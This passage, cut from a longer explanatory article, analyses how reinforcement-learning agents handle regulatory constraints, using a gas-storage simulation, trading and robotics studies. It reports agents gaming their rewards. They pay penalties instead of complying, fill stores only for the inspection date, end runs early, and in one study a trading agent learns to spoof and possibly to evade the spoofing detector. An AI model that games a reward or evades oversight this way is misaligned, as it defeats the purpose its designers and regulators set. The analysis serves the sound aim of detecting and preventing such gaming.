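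CSPO, the method Belouadah and colleagues propose, stayed within the limit on all nine tasks. It combines a multiplier with a squared penalty that applies only during a violation, and it strengthens that penalty where violations respond weakly to changes in the policy. A squared penalty alone leaves a small shortfall, which the multiplier removes. In the small model, the multiplier would still end at 29 and the squared part would be zero at the target. The method still needs some tuning, since Belouadah and colleagues used one strength for walking and running tasks and another for navigation.

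If a multiplier never stops growing, the agent often cannot meet the rule. Roy and colleagues showed this by forbidding a game character ever to touch the ground. The multiplier kept rising, the estimates of future reward became unstable and the agent's performance collapsed. They prevented the collapse by rescaling the weights on the main reward and all the requirements to add up to 1. A requirement can still dominate training, but the size of each update stays bounded.

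In a storage simulation, a penalty weight that keeps growing could mean that the operator can't obtain enough gas in time, that the agent hasn't yet learned how to comply, or that the rule allows no misses in a market where shocks make some inevitable. One way to tell these apart is to train another agent only to fill the store by November. If that agent also fails, the target is probably out of reach.

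Multipliers can also produce an agent that meets every requirement but fails at its main task. This happened when Roy and colleagues imposed five requirements at once. They solved it by adding another, that the agent reach its goal in 99% of runs. A storage operator might similarly need to require a minimum profit or a minimum amount of gas delivered to customers.

### Building the limit into the action

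A built-in limit makes violations impossible, provided the designer's model is accurate. The simplest version is clipping, which Salaorni and colleagues apply to their agent's battery requests. When a limit covers several decisions at once, a program can instead use projection, which searches for a permitted combination close to the one the agent chose.

*Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Multi-Year Asset Management Under Budget Constraints* (Fard and Yuan, 2025) applies this idea to sewer maintenance. One part of the agent decides how much to spend in the current year, within bounds that reserve the minimum needed for later years. Another part gives each area of the sewer network a priority. An optimization program then selects the repairs that bring the largest improvement, weighted by those priorities, so the plan stays within the year's budget whatever priorities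 the agent chooses. Fard and Yuan contrast this with fixed penalties, under which an agent can still overspend and uses much of its training on plans it could never carry out.

Their method works because the program knows the cost of each repair before approving it. When the outcome is uncertain, a designer can build the limit into training instead. Achiam and colleagues choose each policy update to raise reward as much as possible while keeping the predicted cost within the limit. They recalculate the multiplier for each update rather than carrying over its old value, so it doesn't lag. Because the predictions are approximate, they also count the estimated chance of soon entering an unsafe state as part of the cost. In the tests by Belouadah and colleagues, this method still exceeded the limit of 25 on several tasks, with a cost of 33.3 on one.

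A storage target is difficult to build in when the agent sets a price, because the program would have to find a price that guarantees the required stock. In the October example, the operator needed a price of almost 20 to gain the missing 0.29 units. Since the supply shock arrives after the operator has set the price, that price has only about an even chance of meeting the target. Adding a margin of 0.08 units raises the required price to about 26. If October begins with 1.50 units, even the maximum price of 100 is too low, so the program would have had to intervene months earlier. Outside a simulation, nobody knows exactly how suppliers and consumers will respond, so the calculated price would not guarantee the required stock.

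The task becomes much easier if the agent chooses how much gas to inject. Suppose a site can take in at most 0.3 units a month. To reach 2.49 units by 1 November, it needs at least 2.19 on 1 October, 1.89 on 1 September and 1.59 on 1 August. A program can increase any injection that would leave the stock below this path. Unlike milestones based on a typical filling pattern, this path is no stricter than the law, because an operator that falls below it can no longer comply.

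The uncertainty then moves from the stock to the cost. The operator has to buy the gas at whatever price the market sets, and in a severe shortage it may not find enough at any price. Real storage companies can decide on volumes, so a deployed agent could work this way. But if a program overrode the prices in GASRL to guarantee the target, researchers would learn less from the simulation about how an operator with market power behaves.

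### Preference or requirement

Ramirez and colleagues advise designers to decide first whether a quantity is a preference or a requirement. GASRL's deduction for price swings expresses a preference for steadier prices. A fixed weight suits this kind of goal because GASRL has no threshold at which volatility becomes unacceptable, and any threshold would be arbitrary. The storage target has a definite level and date, so Ramirez and colleagues would treat it as a limit.

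The 2025 EU law's allowances for difficult years lower the required level rather than put a price on each missing unit. With a fixed penalty on the 90% target alone, an operator could fall short by any amount in any year when gas was expensive enough.

Fixed penalties still have considerable advantages. They work with standard learning algorithms and need no extra machinery, and Ramirez and colleagues accept that moderate tuning often gives adequate results. If a rule tolerates no misses and the penalty applies only below the target, the weight only has to be high enough without being excessive. Multipliers, by contrast, need a step size and sometimes damping, and they can oscillate.

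Ramirez and colleagues reply that these difficulties call for better methods for constrained problems, since a penalty only moves the difficulty into the choice of weight. This is a convincing argument about how to state the task, but it is less convincing as practical advice to someone who needs a compliant agent now, because agents trained with the plain multiplier in the 2026 comparison broke the limit on four of nine tasks. Stating the limit explicitly at least makes such failures easy to detect.

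A fixed weight is also the right choice when the agent represents a company that faces a known fine, because a multiplier that rose until the company complied would assume compliance instead of testing whether the fine is enough to produce it. If the fine is proportional to the shortfall, though, the multiplier's final value estimates the lowest rate at which the company would comply, which a regulator might want to know before setting the rate.

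A designer can combine these methods in one agent. For a deployed storage operator under a rule that allows occasional misses, a reasonable first attempt would clip injections to what the site can physically handle, put a fixed weight on price swings and use a multiplier for the share of Novembers missed. If the rule allowed no misses, the minimum injection path would be better than the multiplier, provided the operator could always buy the gas. Ramirez and colleagues warn that an agent can meet a limit in training and break it in new conditions, whichever method trained it. For example, an operator trained on supply shocks of around 4% has never encountered the closure of a major pipeline.

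## What compliance cost in simulation

In GASRL's storage experiment, Balaconi and colleagues trained two operators, a baseline with a storage weight of 0 and a regulated one with a weight of 1000, on new supply shocks with a standard deviation of 4%. They then tested each operator at higher volatilities, up to 7%, and averaged the results over 1000 thirty-year repetitions at each level.

The baseline operator already held about 73% of capacity in November, so the 83% target added only 0.29 units of gas, or about nine days of average demand in the model. The experiment therefore measures the effect of topping up a store that was already fairly full.

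The regulated operator had slightly fewer market failures than the baseline operator, and this advantage grew with the size of the shocks. It still made a profit, but clearly less than the baseline. Its prices fluctuated a little more, though the difference appeared statistically significant only at the lower shock volatilities. Average prices did not differ detectably between the two operators. Balaconi and colleagues plot and describe these results but don't give the sizes of the differences. They also don't report how much profit the operator loses for each failure prevented, which is probably the figure a regulator would most want.

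### Why extra gas helps when shocks grow

An operator can make up for lost supply by raising its price or by drawing on stored gas. Raising the price works slowly. If smoothed prices, supply and demand all start at 1, the operator needs a price of about 3.1 to replace 0.04 units within a month, which brings a deduction of 25, and about 4.7 to replace 0.07, which brings a deduction of 48. Stored gas covers the same loss at once, without a price-change deduction.

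Supply shocks also add up over a winter, because they carry over from month to month. Over five months, their total has a standard deviation of 0.25 units at the training volatility and 0.43 at the highest test volatility. Suppose an ordinary winter draws 1.5 units from storage. An operator that starts November with 2.20 units has 0.70 to spare, and one that starts with 2.49 has 0.99. The table shows how often supply shocks alone would use up those spare units if the operator did not adjust its price.

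| Supply-shock volatility | Starting with 2.20 units | Starting with 2.49 units |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | one winter in 430 | one winter in 32,000 |
| 7% | one winter in 19 | one winter in 91 |

The extra gas prevents one failure about every 440 winters at a volatility of 4%, and one about every 24 winters at 7%. GASRL's operators do adjust their prices, so their failure rates should be lower, but the same reasoning explains why the rule helped more when shocks were larger. At the training volatility, the baseline operator had almost no market failures in thirty years, so the rule had little to improve.

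The baseline operator also cannot detect that the market has become riskier, because its state includes the current supply shock but no measure of how volatile shocks are. It can respond to each shock as it arrives, but it doesn't build a larger reserve in advance. At the training volatility, a shock that cuts supply by about a quarter occurs once in 2.8 million months, so the operator probably never encountered one in its 1.5 million months of training. At 7% volatility, such a shock occurs about once every 36 years. The regulated operator holds more gas because of the penalty, so it has the reserve even when its expectations about shocks are wrong.

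The benefit therefore depends on the operator's failure to adapt. In the tests, neither operator learns during the thirty years, whereas a real company would notice within a few winters that supply had become less reliable and might store more without being told to. Balaconi and colleagues could test this by training another baseline operator at 7% volatility. If it chose to hold 83% anyway, the rule would matter only until companies adjusted. The rule could still be worth having, because a supply crisis can do most of its damage in the first winter.

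The tests make ordinary fluctuations larger but leave average supply roughly unchanged. If a country instead lost 30% of its supply permanently, the additional 0.29 units would last about a month.

Another limitation is that the published success rate counts both shortages and overflows as failures, and a fuller store makes overflows more likely. The rule reduced failures overall, but the reduction in shortages can't be determined from this rate. That reduction could be larger than the combined figure suggests, which matters to a government worried about unheated homes.

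### What the operator gives up

At a gas price of 1, keeping 0.29 more units in storage costs only about 0.026 a year in storage charges and lost interest, or 0.8 over thirty years. An operator that kept this gas permanently would pay little more than that, but it would have less room to trade. The baseline operator enters November with 0.80 units of free space, while an operator that meets the target has at most 0.51, so it can buy less when supply is plentiful and gas is cheap.

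The operator could instead buy the extra gas each summer and sell it each winter. But because it sets the market price, buying more raises the price of all the gas it buys that summer, and selling more lowers the price of all the gas it sells that winter. The rule also limits its response to an autumn shortage. The baseline operator can sell from its stock at a high price, but the regulated operator may have to raise the price further to attract gas before the deadline. That would explain both its lower profit and its slightly less steady prices. Balaconi and colleagues do not break down the lost profit by cause.

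Some of the loss may be an accounting effect, because the operator's bank balance excludes the value of its gas until the final month, when it sells whatever is left. The paper doesn't specify whether the chart shows the final balance or an average over the run. If it is an average, an operator that always held 0.29 more units of gas would, at a price of 1, show an average balance about 0.29 lower, even though it owned gas worth that amount.

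Profit is also only one part of the operator's own objective. If training had found the best possible baseline operator, no rule could improve its score on that objective at the volatility it was trained for. Any deductions the rule avoided there by preventing failures would be outweighed by its effects on profit and price swings. That limit does not apply at 7% volatility. Each failure deducts at least 1000, so preventing one failure in every 100 thirty-year runs would be worth at least 10 per run, more than three times the cost of filling the whole store at a price of 1. The regulated operator could therefore score higher than the baseline operator on the baseline's objective, despite earning less money.

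Balaconi and colleagues do not report this combined score for the two operators, although their simulations produce everything needed to calculate it. The score would also help check the training, because if the regulated operator scored higher at the original 4% volatility, the baseline operator could not have been the best available.

The unchanged average price is less informative than it seems, because almost any storage rule would leave the long-run average price in this model nearly unchanged. Over thirty years, supply has to match demand almost exactly, apart from waste, unmet demand and any change in the stock. Adding 0.29 units to the stock once in 360 months takes only 0.0008 units a month, which a lasting price increase of about 0.16% would provide.

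The European Parliament complained in 2025 about the cost of refilling in summer, which an annual average price doesn't show. An operator could charge more in summer and less in winter without changing the average. Customers burn more gas in winter, so their bills might even fall. To test the complaint, the researchers would need to compare the two operators' prices month by month and examine the first year after the rule takes effect, when the operator has to buy the extra gas and the price is most likely to rise.

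### Luck in the tests and luck in training

The paper describes the reduction in market failures as small but statistically significant. With 1000 runs of 360 months, even a tiny difference can be significant. If each operator fails in about one month out of a thousand and failures are independent, the tests could detect a difference of 0.015 percentage points, or one failure every 570 years. Failures probably cluster in bad winters, which would make the tests less precise, but significance alone is still weak evidence that the benefit is large enough to matter.

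The confidence intervals also appear to leave out an important source of uncertainty, which is how much the results would change if the researchers trained both operators again. To choose a learning algorithm, Balaconi and colleagues trained each candidate several times (the paper gives five runs in one passage and ten in another). For the later experiments, they selected the single best trained model and tested it repeatedly. Their description of the storage experiment mentions one baseline model and one regulated model. If the experiment used only one of each, the intervals measure only how much results vary with the shocks in each test.

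If training luck makes profit vary with a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two single operators varies with a standard deviation of 1.4, even if the rule has no effect. With ten operators of each kind, the standard deviation of the difference in average profit falls to 0.45. Running more tests on the same two operators doesn't reduce this uncertainty.

Soft Actor-Critic's performance didn't change significantly when the researchers added a hidden layer, made the layers two or four times as wide, or cut the learning rate to a third or a tenth, which gives some reason for confidence. But these checks concern overall performance, and a change too small to matter there could still be large compared with a slight difference in market failures.

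Incomplete learning could also explain the regulated operator's results. When the baseline operator held about 83% early in training, it had lower profits and less steady prices than it did later, and the regulated operator differs from the finished baseline operator in much the same way. A penalty that jumps by 1000 at the threshold may well make learning harder. The rule is still the more likely cause, because both operators had the same kind of training and the penalty directly rewards higher stocks. But the experiment can't separate the cost of the extra gas from the cost of imperfect learning.

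Training operators at weights of 10, 30, 100 and 300 would help test whether the rule caused the differences. If it did, the differences should emerge as November stocks rise and level off once the operator complies. Several trainings at each weight would show whether this pattern was larger than the variation between trainings. Results from weights of 0 and 1000 alone can't show the pattern, or how much of the lost profit comes from the target and how much from the safety margin that such a high weight encourages.

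The result also covers only one target level, so it is risky to apply it to the 90% target in EU law. In the small storage model from earlier, reaching 83% costs 4.2. Scaling that cost in proportion to the additional gas gives 7.2 for a 90% target, but the true cost is 12.5 because each unit costs more than the one before. GASRL's costs could rise even faster when storage is nearly full, since a 90% target leaves only 0.30 units of free space.

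### One operator in a closed market

GASRL's single operator takes into account how its purchases affect the price of all the gas it trades. Competing companies would each consider only their own gas, so without any rule they might store more than a single company would. But GASRL's operator also receives the full deduction for every shortage, while each of several companies could store less and leave the reserve to the others. The 73% baseline could therefore be too low or too high for a competitive market. Balaconi and colleagues name competing operators and traders as a possible extension.

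The simulated market is also closed, with foreign trade represented only through the equations for Italian supply and demand. In a real shortage, Italy could try to outbid other buyers for liquefied gas shipments, which would make its own stock less valuable than the model implies. But if every EU country fills its storage in the same summer, they all compete for the same gas. A model of one country leaves out this competition, so it may understate the rule's cost.

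The other penalties affect the result too. The deduction for price swings lowers the operator's reward when it responds to a shortage by raising its price, which makes stored gas more useful. With a lower weight on price swings, the baseline operator might prevent more failures by raising its price, and the storage rule would then add less. The researchers used real price data to help choose that weight, but they can't learn from such data what a storage company would give up for steadier prices.

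Monthly price changes in the simulation had a standard deviation of 27%, close to the 25% in European gas futures from 2020 to 2024 but well above the 17% from 2010 to 2024. Balaconi and colleagues suggest that the model resembles the 2020 to 2024 period because they calibrated some of its parameters on recent data.

The seasonal match is stronger evidence, although the simulated low points came slightly earlier than the real ones. Individual simulations varied so much that the researchers also averaged fifty of them to get a clearer pattern.

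Neither match is much of a test of the storage experiment, partly because most of the price data come from the years before 2022, when the EU had no binding filling target. The experiment's main result also concerns rare failures under unusually large shocks, and two models that produce similar prices in ordinary conditions could differ greatly in how often storage runs out of gas. A more relevant test would compare how simulated and real stocks changed after a storage rule took effect.

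### Inventory penalties in trading

Other simulations measure what an agent gives up under a penalty, although few concern regulation. *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Cheridito and Weiss, 2026) studies a market maker, a trader that offers both to buy and to sell an asset and earns the gap between the two prices. Each trade can leave it with an inventory that loses value if the price moves the wrong way. The penalty on such inventories represents the trader's own dislike of risk and has no legal threshold.

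Cheridito and Weiss trained trading agents with and without a penalty of 0.01 per lot of inventory per step, a lot being the smallest tradable quantity. Each agent trades for ten minutes, makes a decision every thirty seconds, and can have orders for up to 2 or up to 20 lots in the market, depending on the setup. They tested the agents over 10,000 sessions in three simulated markets. In the first, all the other traders place orders at random. The second adds traders who react to an imbalance between buy and sell orders. The third also has traders who follow a smoothed version of that imbalance, which causes longer price trends.

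The table shows the average cash flow, with its standard deviation in brackets. The amounts are per lot of trading capacity and exclude the penalty, so they are comparable across weights.

| Other traders | Lots | No penalty | Penalty of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 7.95 (8.20) | 6.03 (2.81) |
| Random | 20 | 5.35 (2.39) | 4.66 (1.41) |
| Random and reactive | 2 | 9.55 (3.05) | 9.11 (2.20) |
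| Random and reactive | 20 | 5.72 (1.28) | 5.68 (1.03) |
| Random, reactive and trend-following | 2 | 9.05 (3.55) | 8.55 (2.40) |
| Random, reactive and trend-following | 20 | 5.16 (1.35) | 4.99 (1.07) |

The penalty lowered both average cash flow and its variability in every case. In the random market with 2 lots, average cash flow fell by 24% and its standard deviation by 66%. In the two other markets, average cash flow fell by 1% to 6% and its standard deviation by 20% to 32%. Cheridito and Weiss conclude that a constant penalty does not effectively control inventory when trading depends on the state of the market, and suggest a penalty that changes with conditions.

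That conclusion seems too strong. Many traders would give up less than 5% of cash flow for a 28% reduction in its standard deviation. The comparison also covers only cash flows, so it doesn't directly show how much inventory the agents held without the penalty. The effect may be smaller in these markets because the agents there already took less risk. With 2 lots and no penalty, the standard deviation was 8.20 in the random market but only 3.05 and 3.55 in the others. A penalty changes less when the agent already avoids most of the penalised behaviour. GASRL's baseline operator was in a similar position, with its store nearly three quarters full.

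Like GASRL, the study compares only two weights and reports variation across test sessions but not across repeated training runs. The smallest difference in average cash flow, 5.72 against 5.68, is just large enough to rule out luck in the tests, but retraining could easily reverse it.

Another experiment in the same paper is closer to a storage target because it has a fixed level and a deadline. The agents above had to finish each session with no inventory, and a program sold or bought back whatever remained. Cheridito and Weiss also trained agents that could keep an inventory of up to half their trading capacity, with no running penalty in either case. Under the looser rule, average cash flow was 4% to 11% higher and its standard deviation up to 8% higher. These figures somewhat overstate what the strict deadline cost, because the remaining inventory was valued at the market's midpoint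 price without subtracting the cost of selling it.

### When a penalty helps the agent learn

In the battery study by Kang and colleagues, the penalty represents a physical limit rather than a regulation. As the penalty's weight rose, the agents tried to exceed the battery's limits steadily less often. The average reward rose at first, then fell as the agents became too cautious. Kang and colleagues attribute the initial rise to the agents learning from the penalty to use the available energy better. They chose a weight of 100 as a compromise.

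The initial rise means that the agent with the lower weight had not learned its task well, and that the penalty helped it to learn. If an agent already made the best possible choices, a heavier penalty could never increase its profit or its total reward, because any better policy would have been available to it before. The difference in profit between a penalised and an unpenalised agent can therefore understate the cost of a rule if the penalty helps training, or overstate it if the penalty hinders it.

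The final agents still tried to charge or discharge the battery beyond its limits. Over a simulated year of 8,784 hours, the agent with a forecast of the coming surplus did so in 204 hours (2.3%), and the agent without one did so in 244. A separate program reduced each of these requests to what the battery could handle.

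## Paying the penalty, or complying only when inspected

An agent can earn a high reward and still defeat the purpose of a rule. It may break the rule and accept the penalty, or comply only when compliance is measured. In both cases the agent is maximising the reward its designer specified, so neither is a malfunction.

### Prices and sanctions

In "Prices and Sanctions" (1984), the legal scholar Robert Cooter distinguished a price, which is money charged for doing something permitted, such as using a car park, from a sanction, which is a penalty for doing something forbidden, such as blocking a fire exit. According to *The Carrot and the Stick* (1985), a summary of the article in the journal *Regulation*, a price usually rises gradually with use, so a small increase in the price changes many people's behavior. A sanction usually jumps as soon as someone crosses the limit of what is permitted.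 It is usually more than enough to deter people, so moderate changes in its size have little effect, but they do respond when the limit changes.

Penalty terms show the same contrast. In the small storage model, doubling a proportional weight from 10 to 20 added 0.1 units of gas, while raising a fixed charge from 10 to 100 added none. People may also obey a law because it is the law, but a trained agent responds only to the deduction from its reward. For the agent, every penalty is therefore a price, and a sanction is a price high enough to make compliance worthwhile.

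Cooter also advised lawmakers to set a price if they can measure the harm in each case but don't know how much of the activity is best. If they know roughly what behavior they want but can't measure the harm, he advised them to impose a sanction. Gas storage looks like the second case. A government can choose a sensible stock level from past winters, but it would struggle to estimate the harm from a missing unit of gas in November, because that depends on the coming winter.

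### The day-care fine

The best-known evidence that people can treat a fine as a price comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000). The study recorded late pick-ups at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for twenty weeks in 1998. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres began to charge 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. They dropped the fine at the start of week 17. The table shows the average number of late pick-ups per centre per week, calculated from the published figures for each centre.

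| Weeks | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5–16, fine in force | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations and say their data can't rule out either. One is that parents had felt they were imposing on a generous teacher, and the fine made the extra time something they could buy. The other is that parents had feared the centre would eventually exclude their child, because the contract didn't mention lateness. On this account, they took the small fine as a sign that nothing worse would happen, and removing it didn't bring the fear back.

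In a passage quoted on Econlib, the economist Ariel Rubinstein doubted that the day-care study took place as the paper reports. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) describes a follow-up with the same design and more detailed records. A commenter on the blog post *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024) calls it a replication that addressed Rubinstein's points about measurement, but adds that it seems never to have been published beyond a rough draft.

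By contrast, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020) found in a survey, reported in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, that fines deterred lateness, with very little sign that they displaced social motives. Respondents returned to their original behavior once the fines ended. Metcalf and colleagues acknowledge that a survey is not a field experiment.

Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, studied a fine for late pick-ups that the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine introduced at its 32 children's centres in January 2013. Late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month to 96. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. The town had also consulted parents beforehand, and it justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused staff. Any of these differences from Haifa could explain the fall. So could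 the lower rate of lateness before the fine, which was 0.6% of pick-ups in Asnières, compared with nearly 5% at the Haifa centres that introduced one.

The Haifa result can't occur in the same way for a trained agent. Suppose that adding a penalty made a perfectly trained agent violate the rule more. Its old behavior already earned the most reward possible before penalties, so the new behavior could earn no more and would incur larger penalties. The agent would do better by returning to its old behavior. When a penalty does increase violations, as one did for the simulated humanoid robot limited to 25% torque, the likely cause is poor training.

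The result matters more when the agent represents a company. A storage firm that faces no formal fine may still fear losing its licence or its good relations with the ministry. If a modest fine replaces those fears, real compliance could drop. But a simulation that adds the fine and changes nothing else will show compliance rising or staying the same.

### When paying defeats the rule

Paying is acceptable when the payment covers the harm and someone can use the money to repair it. If the operator pays enough for each missing unit of gas that a public body can buy and store that unit before winter, the country enters November with the same reserve as if the operator had complied. If the fine instead arrives in January and goes into the general budget, it doesn't replace the missing gas.

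Besides the timing problem, a penalty that works when one operator falls short can fail when they all do. If one operator is short, a public body can probably find the gas elsewhere. But if every operator decides in the same expensive summer that paying is cheaper than complying, there may not be enough gas to buy, and that is the kind of year the rule was written for.

A designer can recognise a paying agent from its November stocks. In the small model with a fixed charge, an operator that pays holds its preferred 2.20 units and doesn't try to get closer to the target of 2.49. An operator that tries to comply but suffers a bad shock ends up just below the target. If an operator's stocks form two clusters, one near 2.20 and one just above 2.49, it is probably choosing each year whether to comply. A paying operator should also miss the target when gas prices are high. Retraining at a higher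 penalty weight is another test, because it should make a paying operator comply more often but can't help one that is already doing all it can.

### Filling the store for one day

GASRL's November check gives the operator a reason to hold enough gas on that date, but not afterwards. The 2025 EU law has the same weakness.

A company that can trade any volume could buy the missing 0.29 units in late October and sell them in early November. At GASRL's storage and interest rates, and a gas price of 1, this would save only about 0.01 compared with holding the gas for a five-month winter. The more important gain would come from selling in November, when prices peak, instead of keeping the gas for an emergency that may never come.

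GASRL's operator can't easily empty its store after the check, because it controls only the price and the market reacts slowly. If both smoothed prices are at 1 and supply and demand would otherwise balance, setting the lowest allowed price, 0.01, draws only about 0.02 units out of storage in a month. Halving the price from November to March draws out about 0.15 units. The regulated operator therefore probably still has much of its additional gas in February, which fits its slightly lower rate of market failures. But Balaconi and colleagues publish no month-by-month stocks for either operator, so readers can't confirm this. GASRL also can't show whether a real company, which can sell large volumes quickly, would empty its store after the check.

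The researchers could test this by exposing both operators to the same shocks, recording the stock every month and subtracting the baseline operator's stock from the regulated operator's. If the difference is 0.29 units in November and still 0.25 in February, the rule has created a winter reserve. If it drops to 0.02 by December, the rule has mainly changed the November figure. Winters with severe supply cuts need a separate comparison, because the reserve is meant for emergencies. Ordinary winters are more informative, because if the reserve disappears then, the operator never intended to keep it.

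Banks provide a well-documented human example. International rules require a bank's leverage ratio, which is its core capital divided by its total exposures, to be at least 3%. Where regulators measure exposures only on the last day of the quarter, a bank can reduce its short-term lending for that day and expand it afterwards. Suppose a bank has capital of 3 and exposures of 110 for 89 days, then cuts its exposures to 100 on the ninetieth. It reports a ratio of 3%, but its ratio based on average exposures is about 2.7%. In October 2018 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the international standards, called such window-dressing unacceptable. In 2019 it revised its disclosure rules so that large banks would also publish a ratio using daily averages for the type of lending that is easiest to shrink.

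### When a detector decides what counts as a violation

A stock of gas is easy to measure, but some rules forbid behavior that no formula defines. US law, for example, forbids spoofing, which means placing an order to buy or sell while planning to cancel it before anyone can trade on it. A spoofer might take a series of steps that are each legal on their own. It buys shares and then places large buy orders just below the market price. Other traders see what looks like strong demand and bid the price up. The spoofer then sells its shares at the higher price and cancels the orders.

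Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), in *Learning Unfair Trading*, used reinforcement learning to analyse what encourages traders to spoof. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, asked whether an agent rewarded only for profit would discover spoofing by itself, and whether a penalty could prevent it. The simulated market had about a thousand other traders, ten of whom were easy to mislead because they predicted prices from the list of waiting orders.

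Byrd wrote a spoofing program by hand and trained a neural network to recognise it from sequences of twenty actions. The network scored each sequence from 0 to 1, with higher scores for behavior more like spoofing, and made 37 errors on a test set of roughly 520,000 sequences. Byrd then multiplied the agent's reward for each profitable sale by one minus the score, so a sale that followed a sequence scored 0.8 earned a fifth of its usual reward. In a second version, the score left the reward unchanged but made the agent less likely to choose actions that would look like spoofing.

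The table gives average daily results in dollars. The last column shows what the ten order-reading traders gained or lost.

| Trading agent | Detector score | Profit | Order-reading traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written honest strategy | 0.000 | 517 | −1,654 |
| Learning agent that can't cancel orders | 0.000 | 405 | −1,776 |
| Learning agent with no restrictions | 0.755 | 61,764 | −756,587 |
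| Learning agent with reduced reward | 0.072 | 19,987 | −86,130 |
| Learning agent with adjusted action choice | 0.043 | 21,871 | −83,964 |

The unrestricted agent learned to spoof without being told to. Reducing its reward cut the average score by about 90% and profit by 68%. Adjusting its choices did slightly better on both. Byrd concludes that both methods let the agent profit without spoofing.

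An agent with a score of 0.755 keeps about a quarter of its profit after the reduction. That is roughly $15,000 a day (the exact amount depends on the score, which varies from sale to sale), still nearly thirty times what the honest strategy earned. On these figures, if honest trading and outright spoofing had been the only choices, the agent would have spoofed and accepted the penalty. It changed because it found another way of trading, with a low score, that kept about $18,500.

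It is unclear what that other way of trading consists of. It may be legitimate, because this agent could place and cancel orders while the restricted one could only buy and sell at the current price. But the order-reading traders lost almost fifty times as much to this agent as to the restricted one, so its trading may include a form of manipulation that the detector never saw in training. Byrd defines spoofing as behavior that gets a high score and acknowledges that the method can suppress only behavior that the detector recognises.

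A second detector, trained on different examples and kept out of the agent's training, would help settle the question. If the agent scored low on the first detector and high on the second, it would have learned to avoid detection rather than to avoid spoofing. This danger is realistic. Byrd describes earlier work by Wang and Wellman, who trained a spoofing agent to disguise its orders as ordinary market making while a detector learned to recognize them.

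Another difficulty is that the law depends on intent. Cooter observed that sanctions usually vary with the offender's state of mind, while prices depend only on the harm. Under US guidance, merely reckless trading is not spoofing, so Byrd suggests that an agent that learns to spoof without its owner's knowledge may not break the law. A detector based on behavior alone can therefore be stricter than the legal rule, and a designer may well want it to be.

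### Ending the run early

An agent can also avoid penalties by ending a run early. A game character that loses points at every step, for example, may learn to walk off a cliff. Roy and colleagues warn that penalties can encourage this behavior, and that bonuses can encourage an agent to prolong a run to collect more of them.

Suppose GASRL ended a run whenever the store ran empty. An operator that expected to miss the target by 0.29 units every November would face a penalty of 1,290 a year, or about 9,800 over thirty years after discounting. Running out of gas once would reduce its reward by little more than 1,000 and, by ending the run, avoid all of those penalties. The storage rule would therefore give the operator a reason to cause the shortage it was meant to prevent.

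GASRL avoids this because every run lasts 360 months whatever the operator does. The operator's state also includes the month but not the year, so the operator can't wait until the final November has passed and then let its stock run down. If a simulation has to end after a failure, its designer can deduct at least as much at that point as the agent could have lost by continuing.

Some methods use early termination as the penalty. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot with an arm to work on the Moon. Whenever the robot exceeds a limit, the method reduces its current and future rewards by a fraction that grows with the violation. For serious events such as a fall, the fraction is 100%.

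Reducing the reward by a percentage for each violation deters violations only when the reward is positive. Suppose the robot earns 1 for its task but loses 3 for using too much power, for a total of −2. A violation that reduces its reward by a quarter changes the total to −1.5, so the robot gains by breaking the limit. A 100% reduction removes the power penalty entirely. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues point out that violations and high power use often occur together, because the violent movements that break a limit also use a lot of power. They therefore replaced each deduction with a bonus that is largest when the robot uses little power and shrinks towards zero as it uses more. No reward is then negative, so a violation can only reduce the total.

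Even with this correction, the robot can exceed its less serious limits and accept the penalty. The reduction for these is at most 25% and is much smaller for slight violations, so Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues expect the best behavior to include some violations whenever the task reward outweighs the reduction. Only the worst violation at each moment counts, so a robot that is exceeding one limit by a wide margin can exceed others by less without any further reduction.

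### Making the check harder to satisfy on paper

The most direct way to discourage operators from complying only on inspection dates is to check more often. But the required level has to fall during the winter, because an operator that had to keep 83% in February could never use the reserve. A regulator might require 83% on 1 November, 60% on 1 January and 35% on 1 March, with exceptions for emergencies. An operator could still dip below the required level between these dates, but it would have to buy the gas back each time at high winter prices.

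Random inspection dates prevent an agent from preparing for a check, provided that its state doesn't reveal the date in advance. If one check falls in a random month between November and March, an operator that complies only in November has an 80% chance of being caught. An operator that falls short in just one month has only a 20% chance, so the penalty for a miss has to be five times as large to deter it as strongly as a check that is sure to catch it.

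Random checks make sense for real inspectors, who can't be everywhere. A simulation can measure the stock every month, so the designer can apply a fifth of the penalty in each of the five months. The expected deduction is the same as with one random check, but it varies less from year to year, which makes it easier to learn from. Basing the penalty on the average stock is less safe, because a very full store in November could offset an empty one in March.

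A measure closer to the rule's purpose would test whether the stock could cover a severe shortage. At a random point in the winter, the simulation could copy the market, cut supply in the copy by 30% for two months and record how much demand went unmet. Gas that the operator had sold on 2 November would not help it in this test. The test would also give the agent frequent feedback about emergencies, which GASRL's penalty for market failures can't do because failures are so rare in ordinary training.

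For spoofing, the corresponding measure would be the harm to other traders. It would have revealed the large losses that the detector's low scores did not account for. But traders also lose money to better competitors, so penalizing every loss would also discourage honest trading. The designer would need to estimate how much of the loss came from misleading orders, perhaps by rerunning the same trading day without the agent's cancelled orders.

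## What storage targets did in the real gas market

GASRL's regulated operator filled its store because missing its storage target would have reduced its reward by more than 1,000 units. In the real market, Germany and the EU as a whole missed their storage targets by a wide margin in autumn 2026, and a month later the European Commission proposed to let the EU target lapse.

### Who answers for a missed target

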